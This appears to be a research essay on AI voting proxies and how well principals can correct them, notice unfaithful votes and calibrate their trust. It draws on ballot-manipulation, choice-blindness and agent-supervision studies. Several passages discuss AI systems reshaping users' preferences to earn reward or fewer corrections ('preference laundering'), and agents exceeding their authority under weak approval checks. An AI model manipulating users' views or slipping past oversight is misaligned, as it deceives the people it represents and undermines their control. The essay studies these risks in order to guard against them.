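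Low and colleagues point out that the site also can't distinguish "my agent got this wrong" from "I have changed my mind", and suggest asking the user which it is. The two need different fixes. If the proxy misunderstood the worker's interview, its earlier votes on the subject are suspect, and other conclusions from the same interview may be wrong too. If she changed her mind after leaving the shipping industry, those votes were faithful when the proxy cast them, and the record needs only a new dated entry. Confusing the two would also distort any estimate of how good the proxy's interviews are.

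Correcting one of a proxy's votes can make its other votes wrong. Suppose the worker reverses her proxy's vote against emissions targets that cost no jobs, and the software replaces "opposes emissions targets in shipping" with "supports emissions targets in shipping". The proxy will now also support targets that would eliminate five hundred jobs. Bobu and colleagues warn of the same danger when a robot keeps rebuilding its model of a person's goals to fit the latest observations.

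Before saving a correction, the proxy could prevent this by showing her what else would change. If it listed three earlier proposals on which it would now vote differently, she might notice that one involved large job losses and add the exception. This takes more of her time, so the proxy should do it only when a correction would affect many votes.

### When feedback changes the person

The standard assistance game has another assumption that matters here, which is that the person's goal θ never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop it. In their model, an AI system's action can change both the world and the person, so θ becomes θₜ, her preferences at time t. If a designer tells the system to maximise her satisfaction at each moment, it maximises:

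R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

Here R(θₜ) is how she rates what the system does at time t, given her preferences at that time. The system can raise the total by serving her preferences or by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points when it shows him the first one, but seeing it turns him into someone who likes them, so the system gains 100 points for each later one. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and his later feedback will be positive.

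Holding the system to Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned those preferences, it would have a reason to keep him believing in them. Learning his preferences again later might not help, because he would give the same answers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it can do very little. One of the cautious objectives permits only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, which in Bob's case means the system does nothing.

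A low number of corrections is not a reliable sign that a proxy is faithful. A company that trained proxies to minimise corrections would reward accurate votes, but also notices that persuaded a worker to accept inaccurate ones. Her record would then match the votes cast on her behalf because her views had moved toward the proxy's. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of a deliberate version, which it calls "preference laundering". In this version, a system gradually encodes its own objectives in a user's preferences while appearing to serve the user's wishes.

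A proxy's record of its user's preferences still needs updating. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a system tied to people's historical preferences suits them less and less as they and their society change. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting a system's influence on those preferences. A designer would estimate how a person's preferences would have developed under some baseline, such as a proxy that gives no advice, and measure how far the actual system moves them from that path. The designer would then limit both the movement at each step and the total.

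Nobody can observe what the worker would have thought without her proxy. A service could estimate the average influence of its proxies' explanations by randomly giving some users an explanation with each vote and others only the facts of the proposal, then comparing how their views changed. The comparison wouldn't show whether a change was good. If the worker learned from the explanation that the targets don't eliminate jobs, she would probably be glad to have changed her mind.

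### Records that show their sources

Low and colleagues conclude that a proxy's memory should consist of separate entries that a user can inspect, edit and trace to the decisions they affected. The worker's dated entry on targets in shipping, for example, would also give her March interview as its source and list the four votes in which the proxy had used it. If she corrected the entry, the software could find those votes, change any that were still open, and show her the rest.

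The source of each entry matters because some entries may be guesses. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants. Companion systems in particular often stored the model's inferences about the user. A voting proxy that did the same could guess that the worker distrusts environmental groups, save the guess, and later treat it as something she had said. The study also found that whether a limit on an agent holds depends on whether it is enforced in code or only stated in a prompt. This is another reason to have ordinary software enforce a proxy's abstentions.

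The proxy also has to find the right entry when it votes. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of personal assistants, compared two kinds of memory on a user whose food preferences changed over time. A summary that a language model kept up to date served this user better than a search for the stored notes most similar to each request. The search could miss lasting preferences that didn't resemble the request, and it couldn't give outdated notes less weight. This was a detailed look at only one user, but it suggests that a proxy could save a correction and still fail to apply it.

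A better record still depends on someone noticing that an entry is wrong. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argues that feedback after the fact isn't enough, and that a system should look for gaps in its information about a person. Since a proxy can be confident about a wrong entry, it could ask about randomly chosen entries on a fixed schedule, instead of only when it is unsure. Suppose the worker has 50 entries, currently fixes 2% of the wrong ones each month, and agrees to answer questions on five entries a month. If her answers are accurate, that monthly rate, c, rises to about 12%, and the long-run share of wrong entries falls from 71% to about 30%. Asking about ten entries a month would lower it to about 19%, if she kept answering.

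## Can people tell when a proxy has voted against their views?

To catch an unfaithful vote, a principal has to look at the notice, notice that she would have voted differently, and report it.

### Looking, noticing and reporting

Suppose the people who use a proxy service look at 20% of their notices, recognise half of the unfaithful votes they look at, and report 80% of the ones they recognise. The share of unfaithful votes they catch is:

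0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08

The catch rate has the most room to improve at the weakest step, which is looking at the notices. If people looked at 40% of notices instead of 20%, the catch rate would double from 8% to 16%. If they instead reported every wrong vote they recognised, it would rise only to 10%.

A proxy with a wrong entry in its record will probably cast several wrong votes, so its principal has several chances to catch one. If she had an independent 8% chance of catching each of ten wrong votes, she would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

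But the chances aren't independent if, say, a fifth of users read every notice and the rest read none. A reader has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of catching each unfaithful vote, so she is almost certain to catch at least one of ten. The others catch none, however many their proxies cast.

| Who looks | Average catches per user out of ten | Chance that a user catches at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at a random fifth of notices | 0.8 | 57% |
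| A fifth of users, at every notice | 0.8 | 20% |

The company would receive the same number of complaints in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to check how many different people complained.

Catching one error can also make people more alert to the next. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers secretly changed three ratings given by each of 88 people, who detected 35% of the first changes, 40% of the second and 47% of the third. The opposite could happen with a proxy, because an explanation that persuades the shipping worker to accept one wrong vote will probably persuade her again when the issue returns.

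Very few users of the debate website Habermolt ever revised what their agents wrote, but the site's data can't show which step in the correction process failed. Researchers can investigate this by altering ballots in an experiment, since they then know which ballots are wrong and can watch what voters do.

### Voters with altered ballots

In many American polling places, voters choose candidates on a touch screen, and a *ballot-marking device* prints their choices on paper, which they can check before feeding it into a scanner. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) modified real voting machines so that every printout had an error in one of 13 contests. They set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and told the 241 participants that the study was about how easy a new machine was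 to use.

Ninety-one of them voted without any prompt to check:

| Step | People | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | 91 | |
| Looked at the printout for at least two seconds | 36 | 40% |
| Identified the error in a survey afterwards | 7 | 19% |
| Told a poll worker | 6 | 86% |

The error went unreported mainly because voters didn't notice it. More than half didn't look, and most of those who looked missed it. Most of those who noticed it reported it, perhaps because a poll worker was standing nearby.

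The other 150 participants received some kind of help:

| Help | People | Looked | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| A reminder at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| A reminder at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| A question at the scanner about whether they had reviewed each choice | 31 | 39% | 13% |
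| A list of candidates to vote for, and the reminder at the scanner | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question at the scanner | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign and the early reminder had no significant effect, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. Speaking to voters once they had the printout worked better, although after the reminder about the official record, almost everyone looked at the printout but only 16% reported an error. The large improvement came when voters had the list to compare with the printout line by line. These groups were small, and of the two with lists, only the one that was also asked the question had a significantly higher reporting rate.

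Voters who caught the error also took longer, averaging 121 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 43 seconds for the others.

Voters in real elections may be no more careful. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks in a polling place. Half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds checking a ballot with 18 contests.

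Voters can nevertheless find these errors. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, concluded from a mock election that most voters can check their ballots accurately but most don't try. In a later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum and colleagues, 2022), participants had to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from, and made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests.

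A principal rarely has such a list. Someone using a voting machine made her choices a few minutes ago and can try to remember them, but the shipping worker may never have made a choice to compare with her proxy's vote.

### Forty complaints in 100,000

Even if individuals seldom catch a wrong vote, a company could learn from their combined complaints. Bernhard and colleagues consider an election with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. An attacker can erase the margin by changing five votes per polling place, since each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If voters catch and correct 20% of altered ballots, the attacker has to alter 6.25 for five changes to go uncorrected, which produces 1.25 complaints per polling place. If voters catch 80%, the attacker has to alter 25, which produces 20 complaints, enough to make officials suspicious.

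Proxy services would be easier to attack in one respect if they sent notices after the decision, because complaints would come too late to restore any votes. An attacker would then need to change five votes per thousand, whatever the catch rate. At a catch rate of 8%, that would produce 0.4 complaints per thousand users. But a service with 100,000 users would have 500 wrong votes and about 40 complaints on the same proposal. If it normally received five complaints, somebody should investigate. To notice the increase, the company would have to compare complaints across users instead of treating each one as a correction to one person's record. It would also have to be honest, since it may be the one that benefits from the wrong votes.

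### People who defend the opposite of what they said

Experiments on *choice blindness* suggest that principals often fail to notice a vote against their views, even when it contradicts something they have said. In these experiments, people fail to object when a researcher swaps their choice for another.

Lars Hall and two other cognitive scientists at Lund University tested this with moral views in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012). They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of some statements, so that a person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The researchers asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two to reversed statements.

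Participants spotted about a third of the reversals straight away when the statements were general principles, and nearly half when they were issues then in the news. 69% of people accepted at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9, the most extreme ratings.

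A second experiment came closer to voting. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people about 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They secretly altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 participants and left the answers of another 47 unchanged. When asked to explain some of the altered answers, participants corrected only 22% of them. Those who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views did no better than the rest.

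The researchers then added up each person's answers, and 92% of participants in the altered group accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 2 in the unaltered group. The paper's best-known figure, that 48% were willing to consider changing coalitions, overstates the effect because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% moved from firm support for one side to firm support for the other.

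In later work, the finding that people fail to notice altered answers has held up better than the finding that their voting intentions change. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the Swedish study before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In 56 face-to-face interviews, people missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who had backed one of the candidates changed their mind. In an online version with 4,848 altered answers, people missed 55%. Five per cent of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

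The online participants had more help than a principal normally would, because the website showed them each answer and asked whether they wanted to change it. Some who said yes may have changed their minds rather than noticed that the answer had been altered. But even when participants kept an altered answer, they reported less confidence in it than in unaltered ones. A service could therefore ask principals how confident they are in a vote and review those with low ratings.

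*Depolarizing American voters* found that giving Americans false feedback about their own answers made them see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly. If a principal doesn't notice a wrong vote, her views might similarly move toward her proxy's.

### Did they really not notice?

All these experiments count a swap as undetected if the person doesn't mention it, but people may have reasons to keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice swaps they don't report. They had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs. Eight times each, participants were shown the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, participants picked out 83% of the swaps they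 had not mentioned. Their pupils had also widened at the swapped photographs, a sign of surprise, whether or not they objected.

Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. With black-and-white photographs of faces, which are harder to remember, another 23 people identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. So some of the blindness seems real, at least for forgettable choices. Nobody in this study defended a political opinion, and people who argue at length for the opposite of their view may be less aware of the swap than people who accept the wrong photograph.

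The two failures need different remedies. If the shipping worker notices a wrong vote but says nothing, an easier way to object would help. If she misses it, she needs a clearer notice or more time.

People who do notice often blame themselves. In the Swedish election study, everyone who corrected an answer said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Five of the 44 people who described a changed ballot in Ann Arbor thought the change might have been their own mistake. A principal could easily assume that something she said in her interview months ago justified the vote. A record that gives the source of each entry would let her check.

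People who are encouraged to object to their proxy's votes will sometimes object to votes that were right. When participants in Grassi and colleagues' study looked back over the faces, they picked out 43.5% of the swapped ones, but also 8.7% of the unswapped ones. If a principal could judge her proxy's votes equally well, and 20 of its 100 votes were unfaithful, she would object to about 9 of the 20 and to 7 of the 80 faithful ones. If only 5 of the 100 were unfaithful, she would object to about 2 of them and to 8 of the faithful ones, so roughly four in five of her objections would be mistaken. The better a proxy gets, the more important it is that the proxy ask her to confirm an objection before it changes her record.

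### Worse bargains that seemed fair

*Project Deal* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then negotiated without consulting anyone.

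The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

The weaker model cost people money. Across all four runs, Opus agents sold the same items for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

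Participants didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight of the people surveyed had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each run, without knowing which model had done it, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. That split could be chance, but with only 28 people, it could also occur if as many as three-quarters of users generally preferred the stronger model's results.

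The 11 weren't necessarily mistaken. Someone might reasonably prefer a run in which she paid a few dollars more for something she liked better, and $38 for a broken bike can seem fair to a seller who doesn't know that another agent got $65. These participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, whereas an ordinary user would see only one and have even less to compare it with.

Anthropic did not plant any deals that went against people's instructions, so the experiment shows that people can miss a difference in quality, not that they can miss a vote against their wishes. A Haiku agent that sold the bike for $38 was still following the instruction to sell it. The closest thing to a wrong vote was an accident in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That mistake was hard to overlook once he had two snowboards, but a shareholder vote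 produces no physical item that would reveal a mistake.

The result is more relevant to proxies that bargain or debate. A principal can't notice that her proxy is weak unless she knows what a stronger one would have won, and she usually can't know that.

### People who watch agents work

Studies of people who supervise AI agents test more directly whether people notice mistakes, because the researchers plant them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

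The researchers traced what people did in the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked, but many checked the wrong thing. One program, meant to add up a member's charges, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should be zero. Similarly, the shipping worker could read her proxy's explanation, decide it sounds like her, and never check whether the emissions targets would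 cost jobs.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, people still rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference needs confirming. If it is real, users of a fairly good proxy may often miss its wrong votes, because most of them come after a run of right ones.

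Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites designed to manipulate their visitors, for example by ticking boxes in advance or adding extra items to a shopping cart. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings they could pause or skip. People got better results supervising the agent than working alone for 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation, the same for 4 and worse for 2. With ticked boxes, for instance, they avoided the manipulation 33% of the time alone and 80% with the agent.

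Yet supervisors noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." The better results came partly from Operator asking for confirmation, and partly from people stopping a task whenever the agent did something unexpected. This is encouraging for proxies in one way, since a principal can block a bad vote without working out exactly what is wrong with it, but only if the proxy shows her the vote before casting it.

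Asking for approval every time is not a reliable safeguard either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority than the other two methods did. Most of the excessive actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

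*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes this partly to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after enough requests. Drawing on earlier research, it also points to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring is another reason for the shipping worker to decide how she would vote, at least on a sample of proposals, before she sees how her proxy voted.

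### Would people do better with votes?

A vote is in some ways easier to check than a program, because it is a single word and the principal needs no technical skill to know what she thinks. She might quickly spot a wrong vote on a subject she follows closely. In Ann Arbor, voters identified 14% of the errors in the five most prominent contests, such as those for governor and senator, compared with about 8% overall. Even 14% is low, given that they had made those choices minutes before.

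Votes are harder to check than code or shopping. A programmer can run the code and a shopper can look in the cart, but the worker has no way to test whether a vote on auditor appointments was faithful to her views. She won't discover a mistake from later events either, because one shareholder's vote almost never changes the outcome. If a proper check took as long as finding a silent defect did, about 11 minutes, checking 200 votes a year would take her around 36 hours, and few people who wanted a proxy to save time would do that.

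Laboratory studies also leave out most of the first step, which is looking at what the agent did. People who have agreed to spend an hour on a study, with a researcher recording them, will nearly always look. At home, they may miss a notice among their other messages. If principals looked at 20% of their notices and then did as well as the programmers, who fixed 39% of silent defects, they would catch about 8% of unfaithful votes. That figure happens to match the invented example, but it combines a guess about reading habits with a result about Python code.

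None of these studies planted unfaithful votes by a personal AI proxy and measured how many the principals caught. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Participants would vote privately on a set of practice proposals, and some weeks later their proxies would send notices about the same proposals, with a few votes deliberately reversed. The researchers would record who opened each notice and who objected. At the end, they would tell participants that some votes were wrong and ask them to pick those out, as Grassi and colleagues did. This would separate people who hadn't noticed from people who had noticed and said nothing. Objections to the faithful votes would give the rate of false alarms.

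If people actually caught 8% of reversed votes, an experiment with 200 reversals would find about 16 catches and estimate the rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The margin would be wider if a few attentive people made most of the catches. Reversing one or two votes for each of 100 or more people would therefore be better than reversing ten for each of 20, and it would also give participants less reason to become suspicious.

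## Does giving feedback make users' trust match the proxy's reliability?

A principal who overlooks her proxy's wrong votes may think it more reliable than it is. Correcting the proxy might fix this, because she has to notice some of its mistakes. It might also make the problem worse, if she assumes that the corrected proxy no longer makes mistakes.

### Measuring trust against performance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act. The shipping worker may rely on a proxy she doubts because she has no time to vote, so a designer can't infer her trust from her behaviour alone.

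A user's trust is calibrated when it matches what the proxy can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust can also be too low, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

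A user's trust can be well calibrated even if the proxy often votes differently than she would. If the worker expects her proxy to match 70% of her votes, and it does, her trust is accurate, and she can decide whether using it is better than not voting.

To measure calibration, a tester can ask her how many of 100 new proposals the proxy will get right, then have her vote on them without seeing its votes. With invented numbers, the results might be:

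| Topic | Proposals | Matches she expects | Actual matches | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and directors | 40 | 28 (70%) | 38 (95%) | −25 |
| Climate | 30 | 27 (90%) | 24 (80%) | +10 |
| Executive pay | 30 | 25 (83%) | 18 (60%) | +23 |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 0 |

Her overall trust looks perfect, but it would lead her to check votes on auditors, which are nearly always right, and leave the votes on pay alone. Lee and See use the word *specificity* for trust that follows the strengths and weaknesses of a system's separate parts, and hers has very little. A single score can capture this if it ignores the direction of each gap and weights each topic by its number of proposals:

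calibration error = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.23 ≈ 0.20

Chance raises this score even for a perfectly calibrated user, because an agreement rate based on 30 votes can easily be eight points too high or too low.

Asking for an expected rate is a reasonable way to measure trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people rated their trust in an AI system's predictions and estimated how accurate the predictions were, and the two answers had a correlation of 0.87. Many researchers measure reliance instead, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026). They vary how trustworthy a system is and see how often people follow it. That works less well for a proxy, which votes whether or not its principal is paying attention.

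Satisfaction can't replace either measure, because the worker may like her proxy for saving her time or arguing well. Even if she sincerely reports that it represents her accurately, that describes only her trust, and calibration also depends on how often the proxy votes as she would. Two users could each rate their proxies nine out of ten even though one proxy matches 95% of its principal's votes and the other 60%.

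### Twelve people who helped build their own proxies

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) studied how people's trust changes when they help design a proxy. He recruited 12 people in the UK to build agents that could represent them in decisions about household energy, such as which tariff to choose.

Each participant answered a survey about their values, personality, home and finances, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description. In an online interview of up to an hour, participants then corrected the description, often by toning down its compliments. One woman pointed out that she was only "moderately" open to new experience.

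Participants then tested their agent by giving their own views on a few scenarios and comparing them with the agent's answers. One scenario was a cheaper tariff that would limit a home's power on winter evenings, so that nobody could use a cooker or a kettle. If the two answers differed substantially, the model revised the description using the participant's comments, and Fell ran the scenario again if there was time.

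Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. In the same survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. None of the participants had seen how their agents answered the new questions.

Those answers matched much less well than the ratings suggest. Some agents took the same side as their principal every time, while others almost never did. Completely opposite answers, such as strong support and strong opposition, occurred only once, but milder disagreements were common.

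The agents were also more alike and more decisive than the participants. Participants sometimes chose a neutral answer, but no agent did, and the agents gave "strong" answers more often. When a question asked for a number, the participants' answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. The agents tended to cite principles such as choice and transparency, while participants talked about things like a sick child or a television programme. Agents agreed with their participants most on questions where the participants agreed with one another, which are the questions where it makes the least difference whom an agent represents.

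One scenario involved slowing electric-car charging when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the principal against. The interviews had not covered car charging, and participants worried about needing the car urgently.

Some corrections also fixed one answer without teaching the agent much. The agents kept supporting a "social tariff", a discount for people on certain benefits, until their descriptions included the principal's preference for other kinds of help. After this correction, one agent opposed a later proposal that included a social tariff, although its principal was neutral.

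### The "overtrust engine"

Fell argues that helping to design an agent can act as an "overtrust engine", which builds confidence in the agent while hiding its systematic errors.

Participants tended to stop testing after a success. Those who saw a wrong answer could suggest a change, and they usually saw a better answer afterward. Suppose a proxy gets 70% of new questions right, and each revision always fixes the question that prompted it but no others. After three questions, every user has seen three right answers, although only 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the proxies got all three right at the first attempt. Each proxy still has a 30% chance of getting the next question wrong. Counting only first attempts would prevent revisions from making the proxy look more reliable than it is.

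The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, as they do with vague psychic readings. An agent's call for "transparency and safeguards" will sound right to nearly everyone. Fell thinks the effect may be stronger when users watch their personal details being added to the description.

Pride may matter too, since people tend to overvalue things they helped to make (the "IKEA effect"). Fell's participants were excited when their agents matched them and disappointed when they didn't, so they may have remembered the successes.

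Finally, people may accept an answer because it makes them look good. One participant liked the idea of a social tariff that costs more at certain times, partly because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer mentioned how hard it can be for households to change when they use power. The participant agreed and said the agent had cleverly captured "everything that I would want".

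This participant seems to have moved toward the agent's view, and such a change isn't always a mistake. Another participant had opposed automated control of appliances, then realised from the agent's answer that they really objected to control by outsiders. A good adviser might have helped in the same way. But because seeing a proxy's answer can change people's views, a tester can't measure its accuracy by showing people the answer and asking if they agree.

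Fell's explanations are plausible, but he did not test any of them separately. The study had no comparison group, so people who had only filled in the survey might have rated their agents just as highly. It used one model and 12 people. Fell asked them whether their agents did a good job, not how many answers the agents would get right, so the study can't show how large the gap was between expected and actual agreement.

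The participants' preferences may also have been unsettled, since few people have firm views on car-charging rules. Some mismatches could have come from people changing their minds between the interview and the survey, and Fell says the survey can't provide a stable truth to score the agents against. But random changes of mind wouldn't explain why the agents never gave a neutral answer, or why their errors on car charging all went in the same direction.

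### Satisfied users in a larger experiment

In the Google DeepMind study of simulated deliberations, Anthis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI policy, in random order and on different topics. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took part in the discussion on their behalf. In the last, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

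At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with taking part themselves at an average of 7.6 out of 10, with having an agent represent them at 6.9, and with the single AI at 6.1. They rated the first two as about equally fair, and both as fairer than the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire given after each process, but the standardised differences in the final ratings give a lower one, 0.33 / 0.57 ≈ 58%.

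Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent represented them. No group gave its preferences twice with nothing in between, so some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency.

Participants generally thought their agents had represented their opinions accurately and had not said things they wouldn't say themselves. But these judgments explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between direct participation and representation, which is good evidence that satisfaction depends on other things. Some people missed having control, and one felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

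Anthis and colleagues report no independent test of whether the agents were faithful. They could have asked each agent to divide the budget privately and compared its answer with the participant's own, but this would have been too easy because the interviewing agent had received the participant's earlier survey answers, including their preferred budget. A fair test would need a budget the agent had never seen. The agents interviewed participants, but participants didn't correct them, so the experiment can't show how correcting a proxy affects trust.

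### Learning whether the AI was right

"Feedback" can mean what a user tells a proxy or what she learns about its accuracy. The second kind has much stronger evidence that it makes users' trust more accurate.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the conditions compared here, the assistant argued for the right answer to the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others didn't. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students adopted its answer:

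| Students' situation | Assistant was right four times | Assistant was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the fifth answer, told the earlier answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of the fifth answer, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct on the fifth, told the earlier answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct on the fifth, not told | 38% | 48% |

When students didn't have the correct answers, they followed a consistently wrong assistant about as often as a consistently right one. Students in the second row rated the reliable assistant as less often wrong, but they still followed the two about equally often.

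Knowing the assistant's record helped students, but it did not fully protect them from wrong answers. In the third row, the assistant's fifth answer was always wrong, and a good record made students three times as likely to accept it. A proxy that has voted correctly on auditors for a year could gain the same undeserved trust on its first vote about data centres.

In another experiment, people already relied heavily on AI advice in the first discussion, before the assistant had any track record. If principals start with the same confidence in their proxies, early tests are mainly needed to lower unearned trust.

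People can also learn to interpret an AI system's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge 50 times whether an AI system was right, given its stated confidence, and told them immediately whether each judgment was correct. With an overconfident system, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and only 19% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the system was probably wrong, 44% of participants still did poorly near the end.

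This is encouraging, but the confidence scores were unusually informative. Someone who interpreted them perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. A proxy's confidence will rarely distinguish its right votes from its wrong ones so well, and few principals will complete 50 rounds of practice.

A plain record of past results may be more useful. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated and observed accuracy considerably affected people's trust, but the confidence score on each prediction barely did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that agents' own statements of confidence may mislead users, and calls for research on whether measured reliability would calibrate trust better. The worker's notice could therefore show that the proxy matched her on 12 of 20 votes about pay, instead of that it is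 95% sure.

She would need to keep seeing new results. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research finding that people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy often lag behind its performance. Lee and See also report that trust holds up better when a system starts out reliable and declines than when it starts out unreliable and improves. An interview that ends with a run of successful tests could therefore make her slow to notice drift.

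None of these experiments involved people correcting a personal proxy. To find out what corrections do, researchers could randomly assign principals to three groups. The first would have no way to correct their proxies, the second would be able to correct them, and the third would be able to submit corrections that the software ignored until the end. Everyone would predict how many of their new votes their proxy would match, then cast those votes.

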